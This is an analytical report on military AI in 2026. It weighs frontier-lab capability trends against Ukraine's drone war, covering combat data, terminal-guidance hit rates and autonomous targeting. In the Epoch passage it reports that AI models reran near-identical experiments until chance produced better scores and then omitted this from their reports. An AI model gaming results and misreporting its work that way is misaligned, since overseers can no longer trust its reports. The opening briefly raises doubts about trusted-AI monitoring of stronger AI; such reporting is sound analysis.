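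Zweibelson's advice is also in tension with his argument that people will be unable to control or even understand AGI. He says the "Free World" must get there first, ideally by a year or two, but a lead is useful only if the leader can control what it has built, at least for a while. He sees the danger and discusses using weaker, trusted AI to watch stronger AI, but he doubts that this would keep working.

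### The laboratory record in late 2026

The best-known measure of recent progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on METR's original plot doubled every four months, a rate that would make them eight times longer in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. In its results, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

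Any one model's horizon is less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because METR then had few tasks long enough to test the model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks.

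None of METR's tasks is a military operation. The trend suggests that armed forces will be able to give AI much longer software tasks, but someone still has to test whether that holds on a classified network with bad data.

Hacking has a much more direct military use. Pruet and colleagues call models' rapid improvement in cyber security an example of "spiky AI", meaning AI that is extraordinary in a few areas without being generally superhuman. This matters for planning because a country could gain a serious advantage in one kind of conflict even if nobody has built AGI.

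Code-breaking would also be directly useful. Pruet and colleagues list threats to encryption, including newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, among the scientific advances that could upset deterrence. A state whose communications were compromised could receive forged messages, misread an enemy's intentions and escalate.

The paper presents this only as an advance AI might make. An agency that found such a flaw in a scheme already in use might also keep quiet about it. Pruet and colleagues point out that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography years before it appeared in the open literature and kept it secret.

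Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is more mixed, and much of it is hidden. In November, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling would be large but well short of the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, and people still do part of the work. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

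*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a direct test of invention by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to devise a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their reports barely mentioned this or left it out.

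Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, already knew of the human technique and still fell short of it, which suggests that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models would have done far worse a year earlier. The experiment bears on the forecasts about weapons research, though it has no direct military use. A ministry that asked an automated scientist for a better submarine detector would need people who could tell a discovery from a lucky run, and its sea trials would take much longer than rerunning a program.

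Ordinary office work may be closer to what a military headquarters needs. Epoch tested models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded their work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65 per cent on average. In an earlier trial by an Epoch researcher, AI failed every task.

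Even OpenAI's researchers did not claim in February 2026 that general AI had changed the foundations of national power. Pruet and colleagues wrote that either the models were not yet capable enough or people had not found the right ways to use them. If the models were too weak, the laboratory results since then should worry defence planners a great deal, but better models may also go unused if people still don't know how to use them well. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy whom they interviewed, thought that the military impact of AI would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorbed it.

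## The view that battlefield and laboratory AI belong to one development

Some people see no need to choose between the drones and the frontier models, because they think armies and AI developers draw on the same advances in machine learning and supply each other with data and software. On this view, a country that neglects either will eventually fall behind in both. Eric Schmidt is the most prominent person to hold it, though his actions show this more clearly than any one essay does. Ukrainian officials hold a version of the view and have built a trade in combat data around it.

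### Eric Schmidt's several roles

Schmidt, who ran Google and chaired NSCAI, also co-founded and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, which runs an AI trade fair in Washington. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes the fair as full of technology executives and defence officials.

On 3 July 2025, Eric Schmidt signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister as chief executive of Swift Beat, an American maker of AI-powered drones. Swift Beat would supply interceptors, reconnaissance quadcopters and strike drones at cost, including hundreds of thousands of drones that year, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *Billionaire and ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt is making drones for Ukraine* (2025) traces the business to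 White Stork, which changed its name to Project Eagle after Forbes wrote about it in 2024. Swift Beat has since become Perennial Autonomy, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

Earlier in 2025 Schmidt and Hendrycks had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes that states deter one another from bids for AI dominance. The paper states that general-purpose AI can pose larger-scale dangers, while drones have a "more conventional yet increasingly pivotal role" in battle. It connects the two through manufacturing, since a country whose superintelligence produced a complete plan for missile defence might still have to wait for its factories to build it. By this reasoning, a country that learns to mass-produce drones is also preparing to build whatever AI invents later.

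In August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI, and worried that it was "bypassing crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exists" (quoted in SFist, 2025). They thought China cared much less about surpassing human intelligence and much more about using existing AI, and that the United States could fall behind as a result. They asked why American farmers were not holding competitions, as Chinese farmers do, to see who could use AI to improve a harvest the most.

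### Whether his positions fit together

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, read the article as a retreat. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, he compared it with a *Wall Street Journal* piece from a few months earlier, in which Schmidt had expected AI to match the world's top scientists, probably by the end of the decade. Schmidt and Xu now wrote that science had "yet to find a clear path" to intelligence beyond the human level. Farrell thought the change mattered for policy because he credited Schmidt, more than anyone else, with assumptions that many in Washington had come to share: that competition with China matters more than anything else, that AGI is close, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that American control of advanced chips can hold China back.

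Schmidt's other statements make it hard to believe that he had given up on AGI. In July 2025, a month before the article, he told a summit in Paris that he expected AI to transform the world in about six years, according to RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, the organisers' summary of the speech. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reports that in December he predicted at Harvard that AI would learn to improve itself within four years, and called for limits on it. These forecasts concern different milestones, so they don't strictly contradict one another. Still, it is odd that he saw no clear path in August but gave a four-year timetable in December. METR's later finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic fits the December forecast better.

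Schmidt's priorities have changed less than his predicted dates for AGI. One can believe that AGI may come soon and needs planning for, that a crash programme to build it would be dangerous, and that the government should meanwhile put existing AI to use, so *Superintelligence Strategy* and the *New York Times* article are compatible on these points. They differ over China. The deterrence scheme assumes that great powers watch each other's AI projects closely enough to sabotage them. If China is as relaxed about superintelligence as Schmidt and Xu suggest, the projects most likely to provoke an attack are American. China would also have to care enough about AGI to fear a rival's version while hardly pursuing its own. That is possible, but neither text explains it.

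Schmidt says the war in Ukraine changed his mind about fighting rather than about AGI. When Gardels asked him about the wars in Ukraine and Iran in *AI & Drones* in 2026, he said his many trips to Ukraine had overturned almost everything he thought he knew about how wars work. He now sees war as a contest between whole systems for seeing, deciding, striking and updating, in which no single drone or missile matters much. He expects robots to go into battle before people. He also expects people to supervise many weapons without approving every shot, because jamming will cut the link to the operator, but he wants people to keep the decision over nuclear weapons.

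AGI does not come up in the interview. Schmidt comes closest when he says that the data centres where companies train AI might look like military targets, and that the United States, China and Russia ought to be discussing this now. He also says that Ukrainian drone units caused 96 per cent of Russian casualties in March 2026. Even if that figure is right, it is evidence for drones more than for AI, since pilots still fly most of them.

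He came closest to a single argument at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. The Sociable (2026) quotes him as saying that every successful war will have AI as its "strategic base" and its "targeting base", that this takes a lot of training data, and that Russia and Ukraine were already living through it. He added that software able to write code can also write cyberattacks. Target recognition and automated hacking both rely on machine learning, but a model can be excellent at one and useless at the other. He mentioned both without showing that progress in one brings progress in the other.

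### Ukraine's "war of operating systems"

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry founded in March 2026, told Reuters in June that AI systems would eventually merge into one network overseeing the battlefield. He said this would lead to a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, if the war lasts that long (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*).

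Ukraine already uses AI to steer drones, help plan operations and analyse Russian missile attacks. Tsvok wants a single system that draws on data from the whole 1,200-kilometre front and recommends decisions at every level, from a front-line unit to strategic command. He expects the side with more data, and a better understanding of it, to have the advantage. An air defence commander told Reuters in April that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan its drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten the planning for each attack.

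None of this requires AGI. A network of narrow programs, each doing one job and passing on its results, would satisfy most of Tsvok's description, and CSIS's account of the war suggests that Ukraine is starting with such programs. CSIS found that AI greatly improves particular functions and replaces 99 per cent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text, but that systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. A general-purpose model could make the network much more capable, because someone or something has to weigh a drone sighting against a supply problem and an intercepted message. Using such a model would involve frontier laboratories in the war far more directly than any drone does.

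The forecast has two weak points. A unified network has to keep communicating despite Russian jamming, so headquarters may get their operating system well before troops in the trenches do. Tsvok also runs the office responsible for building it, so he is describing a plan as well as predicting an outcome. Ukraine keeps a person in the loop on combat decisions for now, but Tsvok thinks AI systems could eventually outpace people. If they do, that rule would come under the pressure Schmidt describes, because the side with fewer restraints seems to have an advantage.

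### Combat footage as training data

Video is the most concrete link between the front and the developers. By December 2024, the Ukrainian non-profit OCHI had collected 2 million hours, or 228 years, of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Ukraine launched an official channel for such material, Brave1 Dataroom, on 20 January 2026 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*, 2026). It runs on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company with many military customers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a collection of ordinary and thermal images of flying targets, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The first aim was to help interceptor drones find and destroy these targets without a pilot.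 The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies now have access, and that the images were taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors.

At first only Ukrainian developers who passed a security check could apply for access. *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the government also offered data to allies for training semi-autonomous weapons. Foreign companies can also use a related platform, Avengers Labs, which holds millions of labelled frames from combat flights. In August Britain announced that it would be the first international partner to have access to that platform.

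Yurii Myronenko, an inspector general at Ukraine's defence ministry, told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their code to a secure platform, which trains the model on the footage there, and that they cannot copy or extract the data. This protects secrets and probably also Ukraine's bargaining position, since a developer who wants to keep up with new Russian drones and camouflage has to come back for more training. The Insider reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called the arrangement "win-win" after meeting Palantir's chief executive in May. Partners get real data from a modern war, and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner.

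A separate private market has also developed. Enabled Intelligence, an American company that labels data for the US military, announced in June 2026 that it would offer more than 500,000 hours of training-ready drone footage from the war, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The labels mark objects in the air, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. At 25 frames a second, 500,000 hours comes to 45 billion frames. But consecutive frames are usually almost identical, and much of any flight passes over empty fields, so a smaller set with more varied targets could easily be more useful for training.

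Software also moves from research to the front, though this half of the exchange is less well documented. The Ukrainian ministry says that companies use the Dataroom to fine-tune models as well as to train them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and a small firm would most naturally start with an openly published image-recognition model. The ministry does not say which models the firms use. If they are small vision networks in the tradition of AlexNet and SqueezeNet, drone makers owe a lot to AI research in general but little to the latest work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

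### Whether the footage improves general-purpose models

So far the evidence points to narrow vision models. The Dataroom's stated uses are detecting, classifying and intercepting aerial targets. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence's collection is for computer vision and video analysis. The UK government says its deal could "revolutionise all parts of public life", but the pilot projects in its *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* are much more modest. One turns buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that guards military bases against intruders. Another explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots.

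The gains are likely to stay narrow, because training on labelled frames of Shahed drones does not obviously improve a model's ability to write software or plan a supply route. Ukraine's security rules are another obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of AI chips, and a laboratory could hardly move that operation inside a Ukrainian government platform. Fine-tuning a smaller model there is much more practical.

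A general-purpose model that accepts images could still learn from the footage to describe a battlefield more accurately. To show a broader benefit, a developer would have to train two copies of such a model, one with the combat data and one without, and compare them on tasks other than spotting targets. None of these announcements reports such a test.

Records of decisions might be more useful to a general-purpose model than pictures. If Tsvok's network logged what each commander knew, what the system recommended, what the commander ordered and what happened next, it would hold examples of military judgment that no laboratory has. The examples would be messy, because a bad order can succeed by luck, but they would involve the abilities people mean by general AI. A frontier model that writes good code can also help engineers build drone software, even if the model never runs on a drone. Both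 links are plausible, and either would support the idea of a single development more than another million hours of video would.

### What the believers sell

Nearly everyone who promotes the exchange has something to gain from it. Palantir supplies the Dataroom's software, and The Insider considers Ukraine the company's largest testing ground for military AI. Enabled Intelligence sells labelled data. Ukraine's government wants AI and computer vision on every drone at the front as soon as possible, and it needs foreign partners to do that.

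Schmidt says privately that he makes no profit in Ukraine, according to Ukrainska Pravda, and the promise to sell at cost is consistent with that. But a combat record is worth money elsewhere. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Perennial Autonomy a three-year contract for counter-drone systems worth up to $500 million, DroneLife (2026) reports. The systems include the Merops interceptor, which the company developed for Ukraine and which US forces now use against Iranian Shaheds. Air Force Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026) puts the price of a Merops at about $15,000, compared with $30,000 to $50,000 for the drone it destroys. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, praised the deal and mentioned the company's close work with Ukraine's forces in *Chairman Wicker Commends Pentagon for Accelerating Counter Drone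 Production with New Contract* (2026).

Schmidt has also been one of the main investors in D3, a fund that had backed 16 defence start-ups, most of them Ukrainian, by July 2025. Some Ukrainian manufacturers told Ukrainska Pravda that they suspect him of wanting to get their technology for free and sell it later at a much higher price. Others fear that he will push them out of the market. These are mostly anonymous complaints from competitors, who have interests of their own.

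As chair of NSCAI, Eric Schmidt was urging the Pentagon to adopt AI before he founded any of these drone companies, so money does not fully explain his view. His financial interest does affect how much weight some of his advice deserves. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the great powers could compete in other arenas instead of for a monopoly on advanced AI, and one of the two arenas it names is drone manufacturing.

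## How much AI guidance improves a drone's chance of hitting

Most arguments from the war, like Schmidt's casualty figure, show how much damage drones do but not how much of it depends on AI. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that Ukraine's defence minister announced 819,737 successful strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, all confirmed on video. This total doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out misses and so can't give a hit rate.

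Even a rough estimate is hard to make. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, Molloy puts Ukraine's consumption at more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million over the year. That would be about one strike for every three drones. But a bomber drone can return and strike again, and some of the drones Ukraine used up were probably for surveillance rather than attack. The ratio also combines drones with and without AI guidance.

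### Why pilots lose their drones near the target

An FPV pilot steers by live video and needs a radio link to the drone. As the drone descends towards its target, hills, trees and buildings come between it and the pilot, who may be 10 kilometres away, and the signal fades. The point at which terrain cuts off the signal is called the radio horizon, and pilots often lose the drone there, just when steering matters most. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. His *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) describes pilots who pointed the drone at the target from above and hoped inertia would carry it there.

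Jamming drowns out the pilot's signal with stronger noise. CSIS reports that some Russian jammers protect only the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. A drone still has to cross that distance to hit the target. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 22 to 33 metres.

Terminal guidance lets a drone make its final approach without the link. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it while the signal is still good. Software on the drone then follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. At the event behind CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Gregory Allen compared this to a heat-seeking missile, except that the drone follows an image instead of an engine's heat. The software typically flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according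 to *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, for which Breaking Defense interviewed Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's study.

AI guidance cannot help if the pilot loses the link before finding a target, because the software has nothing to follow. Fog, rain and snow also blind the camera, whether a pilot or software is steering. Molloy writes that a Russian column attacked Pokrovsk in dense fog in November 2025, when Ukrainian drones would normally have wiped it out. Even a drone that hits may not destroy its target. Drone operators told CSIS that guided drones strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so one will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it.

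### Why the models are small

The software on Ukrainian drones must analyse 30 or more video frames a second, each with millions of pixels, which is demanding for cheap chips. But an attack drone usually flies once, so shrinking the model makes more sense than paying for a better computer.

Small models can also be more accurate. The defence ministry's Avengers team, which builds AI for analysing drone video, found that several models trained on different kinds of footage did much better than one comprehensive model. A reconnaissance drone sees a tank from high above, while an FPV drone sees it from low down and close up, so footage from one may be poor training data for a model used on the other. The type of camera and the stretch of front also matter. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the Ukrainians had first wanted one huge platform to do everything, then slowly realised they could train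 useful models on very small data sets.

Retraining can also be quick. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone. A model trained on a small data set may memorise its training pictures instead of learning what a tank looks like. Avengers therefore tests models on separate images, in which the same tank may be a different colour, hidden in a bush or under an anti-drone net.

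Ukrainian firms developed most of the guidance algorithms by retraining free, publicly available models on combat data. This supports the view that the frontier laboratories' latest work has contributed little to guided drones.

### Where the best-known estimate comes from

In March 2025 CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of success from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

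These figures are roughly consistent. If every drone has the same chance p of hitting, and one attempt does not affect the next, a unit needs 1/p drones on average for one hit. That is about 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. The gap is wider for a commander who wants to be nearly certain of a hit. A 94 per cent chance of at least one hit takes two drones at 75 per cent and 17 at 15 per cent.

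In practice, attempts on the same target affect each other's odds, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the fifth. Suppose half of all targets have no jammer and drones hit them 29 per cent of the time, while the other half have one and drones hit them 1 per cent of the time. The average chance of a hit is still 15 per cent, but the average number of drones needed per target is now about 52, because each jammed target takes 100 on average, more than any commander would send. Terminal guidance ought to help most against jammed targets, and an average hit rate doesn't show how much it does.

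A bigger weakness is that CSIS bases these figures on the agreement of several interviewees from different military organisations and companies, and cites no trial or count of launches. Their agreement is some evidence, because they had seen far more drone strikes than any outside analyst. But some of them sell guidance systems, and they may all have heard the same numbers from each other. It is also unclear which attempts they counted. If they counted only drones that got close enough to lock on, and a quarter of drones never get that far, a success rate of 75 per cent falls to 56 per cent per launch.

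The benefit also depends on who is flying. CSIS describes it as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting hit rate of 20 per cent, while a rise from 15 to 75 per cent would be fivefold. But front-line operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. For a pilot who already hits with 40 per cent of drones, reaching 75 per cent would not quite double the hit rate. Novices gain much more, and they can learn to use the guidance in a day or less, whereas Ukraine's basic course for drone pilots takes about five weeks, according to Jajcay.

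### One unit's record and other field reports

Jajcay recorded that in 43 per cent of his team's sorties, the drone reached the intended target, hit it and exploded. If he included missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference, the figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. What is counted can therefore explain much of the difference between his 43 per cent and CSIS's 10 to 20 per cent.

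Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties. If terminal guidance had saved all those drones and each had hit its target, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent, only 1.7 times the original rate. CSIS's range of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore possible, but close to the ceiling for this team. In about another 10 per cent of sorties, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed to detonate, which better steering would not have prevented.

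Jajcay's figures come from one team in one heavily contested sector, and he gives percentages without the number of sorties. His main complaint, which would stand even if every drone hit, is that most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck successfully, and fewer than one in ten achieved something that only an FPV drone could do. A sortie cost about $500, and a mortar shell less than $100. He advised NATO armies to ensure they had good mortar teams and to buy higher-quality loitering munitions for the few targets that need them.

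Watling and Reynolds, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, visited Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which they describe as field notes rather than an academic study, they reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The remaining 20 to 40 per cent is a higher success rate than CSIS's figure for drones without AI. If the true average without AI was about 30 per cent, reaching 75 per cent with AI would multiply hits by 2.5 instead of five.

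The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that follows the fighting daily, cast doubt on the higher end of CSIS's comparison. Its report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. One Ukrainian manufacturer had been testing machine vision, software that remembers a target's image and follows the target, for almost two years and still called it "raw". He said that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances, but that front-line quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS had given an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Both organisations relied on manufacturers' accounts, probably of different products.

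Russia had similar trouble. In a January 2024 video, a Lancet-3 loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks, but CSIS describes one widely used Ukrainian system as able to strike targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

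Some of this disagreement is over what counts as AI. The Institute for the Study of War mostly reserves the term for drones that can find targets and adapt without an operator, and classes target lock as machine learning, so even a drone with flawless terminal guidance would not meet its standard. CSIS agreed that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. The two still disagree about whether target lock worked well on cheap quadcopters in early 2025. CSIS's account suggests a compromise, because it describes the guidance as most effective against large targets such as tanks and artillery. A success rate of 70 to 80 per cent is believable for a good system attacking a tank, but much less so as an average across all guided drones and targets.

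### A cable instead of a computer

Both armies also found a way around jamming that needs no AI. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. There is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can keep control when the drone is behind a hill or inside a building. At the CSIS event, Bondar said that "AI is really hard" and that attaching a drone to a cable was a much simpler solution.

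Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, first documented Russian drones of this type in March 2024, and Ukraine copied them within about a week, according to Molloy. One manufacturer told her that his company had made one in 2022, but the cable was far too expensive. Russia was first to use them in large numbers. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russia's unmanned systems, said at the CSIS event that these drones were largely responsible for pushing Ukrainian troops out of most of Russia's Kursk region.

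The cable adds weight, which reduces the explosives the drone can carry, and it can snag on trees. Pilots had to fly slowly through the woods in Kursk, where Ukrainian soldiers shot some of the drones down with shotguns. The pilot also can't easily circle a target or turn back without tangling the cable. Several pilots whom Jajcay knew resisted using these drones. In 2025 they cost about twice as much as radio-controlled drones of similar range.

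In April 2026, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put cable-controlled drones at 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones and 24 per cent of Russian ones. By September, they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its share may be well above the average.

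A control cable and AI terminal guidance solve much the same problem, so comparing their hit rates helps show what AI adds. If cable drones hit as often as guided ones, most of the benefit of guidance comes from keeping the drone under control, which a person can do just as well with a good connection. AI would still have an advantage with inexperienced pilots. Neither army has published a fair test, which would send both types and ordinary radio drones against similar targets in the same sector and count every launch.

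Radio links have also improved. Molloy describes a shift from analogue to digital video, with signals that hop between frequencies and are harder to intercept or jam. A rise in Ukraine's hits since 2024 could therefore have come from better radios, cables, more experienced pilots or AI, and the official strike count does not show how much each contributed.

### Who flew the drones of 2024

In the early years of the drone war, AI-enhanced drones were such a small share of Ukraine's drones that the doubts about their hit rates hardly matter. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, according to CSIS, while it built nearly 2 million drones in all, so they made up about 0.5 per cent of the total.

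If Ukraine had flown all 2 million drones against targets that year, their hit rates might have fallen at the middle of CSIS's two ranges, 75 per cent for AI drones and 15 per cent for the rest. The 10,000 AI drones would then have scored 7,500 hits and the other 1,990,000 would have scored 298,500, making the AI share about 2.5 per cent of the 306,000 total. Even at the ends of the ranges most favourable to AI, 80 per cent for AI drones and 10 per cent for the rest, that share would be only about 4 per cent.

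The 10,000 figure is the weakest number here because, as Bondar cautioned, it covered only drones that definitely had AI guidance, and the real total might be much higher. If it was ten times higher, AI drones would have made about 21 per cent of the hits. But they arrived late. According to Breaking Defense, this kind of guidance was still unworkable on small, cheap drones in early 2024, and reports of Ukrainian AI drones began to reappear only that autumn.

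People piloted almost all of the drones that first impressed officials. Their performance was good evidence for buying cheap drones in large numbers and training people to fly them, but much weaker evidence for narrow autonomy, even though many of the same officials and companies talked about drones and AI as if they were one subject. Horowitz's idea of precise mass holds up fairly well, because it depends as much on cheap commercial parts and the spread of precision weapons as on AI.

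Bondar estimated that Ukraine's military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If 1 million AI drones hit 75 per cent of the time and 1 million other drones hit 15 per cent of the time, the AI drones would score 83 per cent of the hits, and total hits would be about three times the 2024 figure. Breaking Defense suggested that the plan would easily mean a twelvefold increase in killing power, which is far more than CSIS's hit rates can support for that many drones. Bondar's estimate covers what the military wanted, so it does not show how many AI drones reached the front.

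### What changed by 2026

The scepticism of early 2025 is now partly out of date. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, replied that Jajcay had been right to be disillusioned at the time, but that AI guidance had since largely solved the jamming problem. According to Axe, short-range FPV drones began getting AI guidance on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, such as the Hornet made by Schmidt's Swift Beat, followed in 2026 and began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys that spring. If these drones regularly hit moving convoys, the problem with moving targets has at least eased.

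Pilots have given similar accounts. *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a Gaze article relaying a Reuters report, quotes a member of Ukraine's 58th Brigade with the call sign Mex, who described hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" the drone would have reached it without AI guidance. Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (May 2026) that Ukrainian drones were using machine vision for the last several hundred metres of an attack. These accounts are strong evidence that terminal guidance is no longer experimental. They do not include hit rates, though, and a pilot is more likely to tell a reporter about a long-range hit than about a miss.

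AI has spread unevenly across kinds of drone. Interceptors are now a large part of Ukraine's air defence, and Molloy reports that the military was receiving 1,500 a day in early 2026. But Maria Varenikova of the *New York Times*, in an article JL (2026) reposted in June, counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. Human pilots must have made most of the other interceptions. A Ukrainian serviceman told Molloy that manufacturers were all working towards fully autonomous interceptors but were "not there yet".

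Long-range drones have moved further towards autonomy. In 2025 CSIS found that the Lyutyi, which has carried out many of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, was still mainly controlled manually on its final approach. A year later, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). These drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images.

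The success rates of Ukraine's long-range drones have not risen steadily. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that in June 2026 the FP-1, one of the main drones in the long-range campaign, was showing signs of recovery after a long, steep decline in effectiveness. Air defences can outweigh any improvement in guidance. A more recent RUSI study, summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, found that only about one in ten drones gets through to its target in attacks on well-defended sites. At that rate, even perfect terminal guidance could produce at most about ten hits per hundred launches.

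## Whether weapons in Ukraine choose their own targets

Most hit-rate estimates are for drones that attack a target a person has already marked. If some weapons in the war now choose their own targets, armed forces have given them a much bigger decision than how to steer the last few hundred metres. Such weapons could still have narrow abilities, since a drone that chooses on its own which truck to hit may be able to do nothing else.

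### Navigating, recognising, selecting and engaging

An attack involves four functions: navigating to the area, recognising possible targets, selecting one, and engaging it, which means steering into it and setting off the warhead. A weapon can perform some of these alone and leave the rest to an operator, so calling it "autonomous" is vague unless the speaker also names the functions it performs alone.

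Navigation is the oldest autonomous function in these weapons. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored pictures in the 1980s, as Ukraine's long-range drones do now, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons. Terminal guidance lets a weapon engage a target on its own.

A drone can be programmed to select targets with a simple rule, such as attacking the first object that the recognition software scores as at least 80 per cent likely to be a tank. Avoiding false targets is harder. When a person marks the target, the software only has to follow it, but a drone searching alone could mistake something else for a target in any frame. At 30 frames a second, it examines 18,000 frames in a ten-minute flight, so one false alarm per 10,000 frames would produce about two false targets per flight.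 Requiring a match in several frames in a row helps only partly, because a puddle that looks like a vehicle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that AI targeting mistook shiny puddles for vehicles and that trees confused it.

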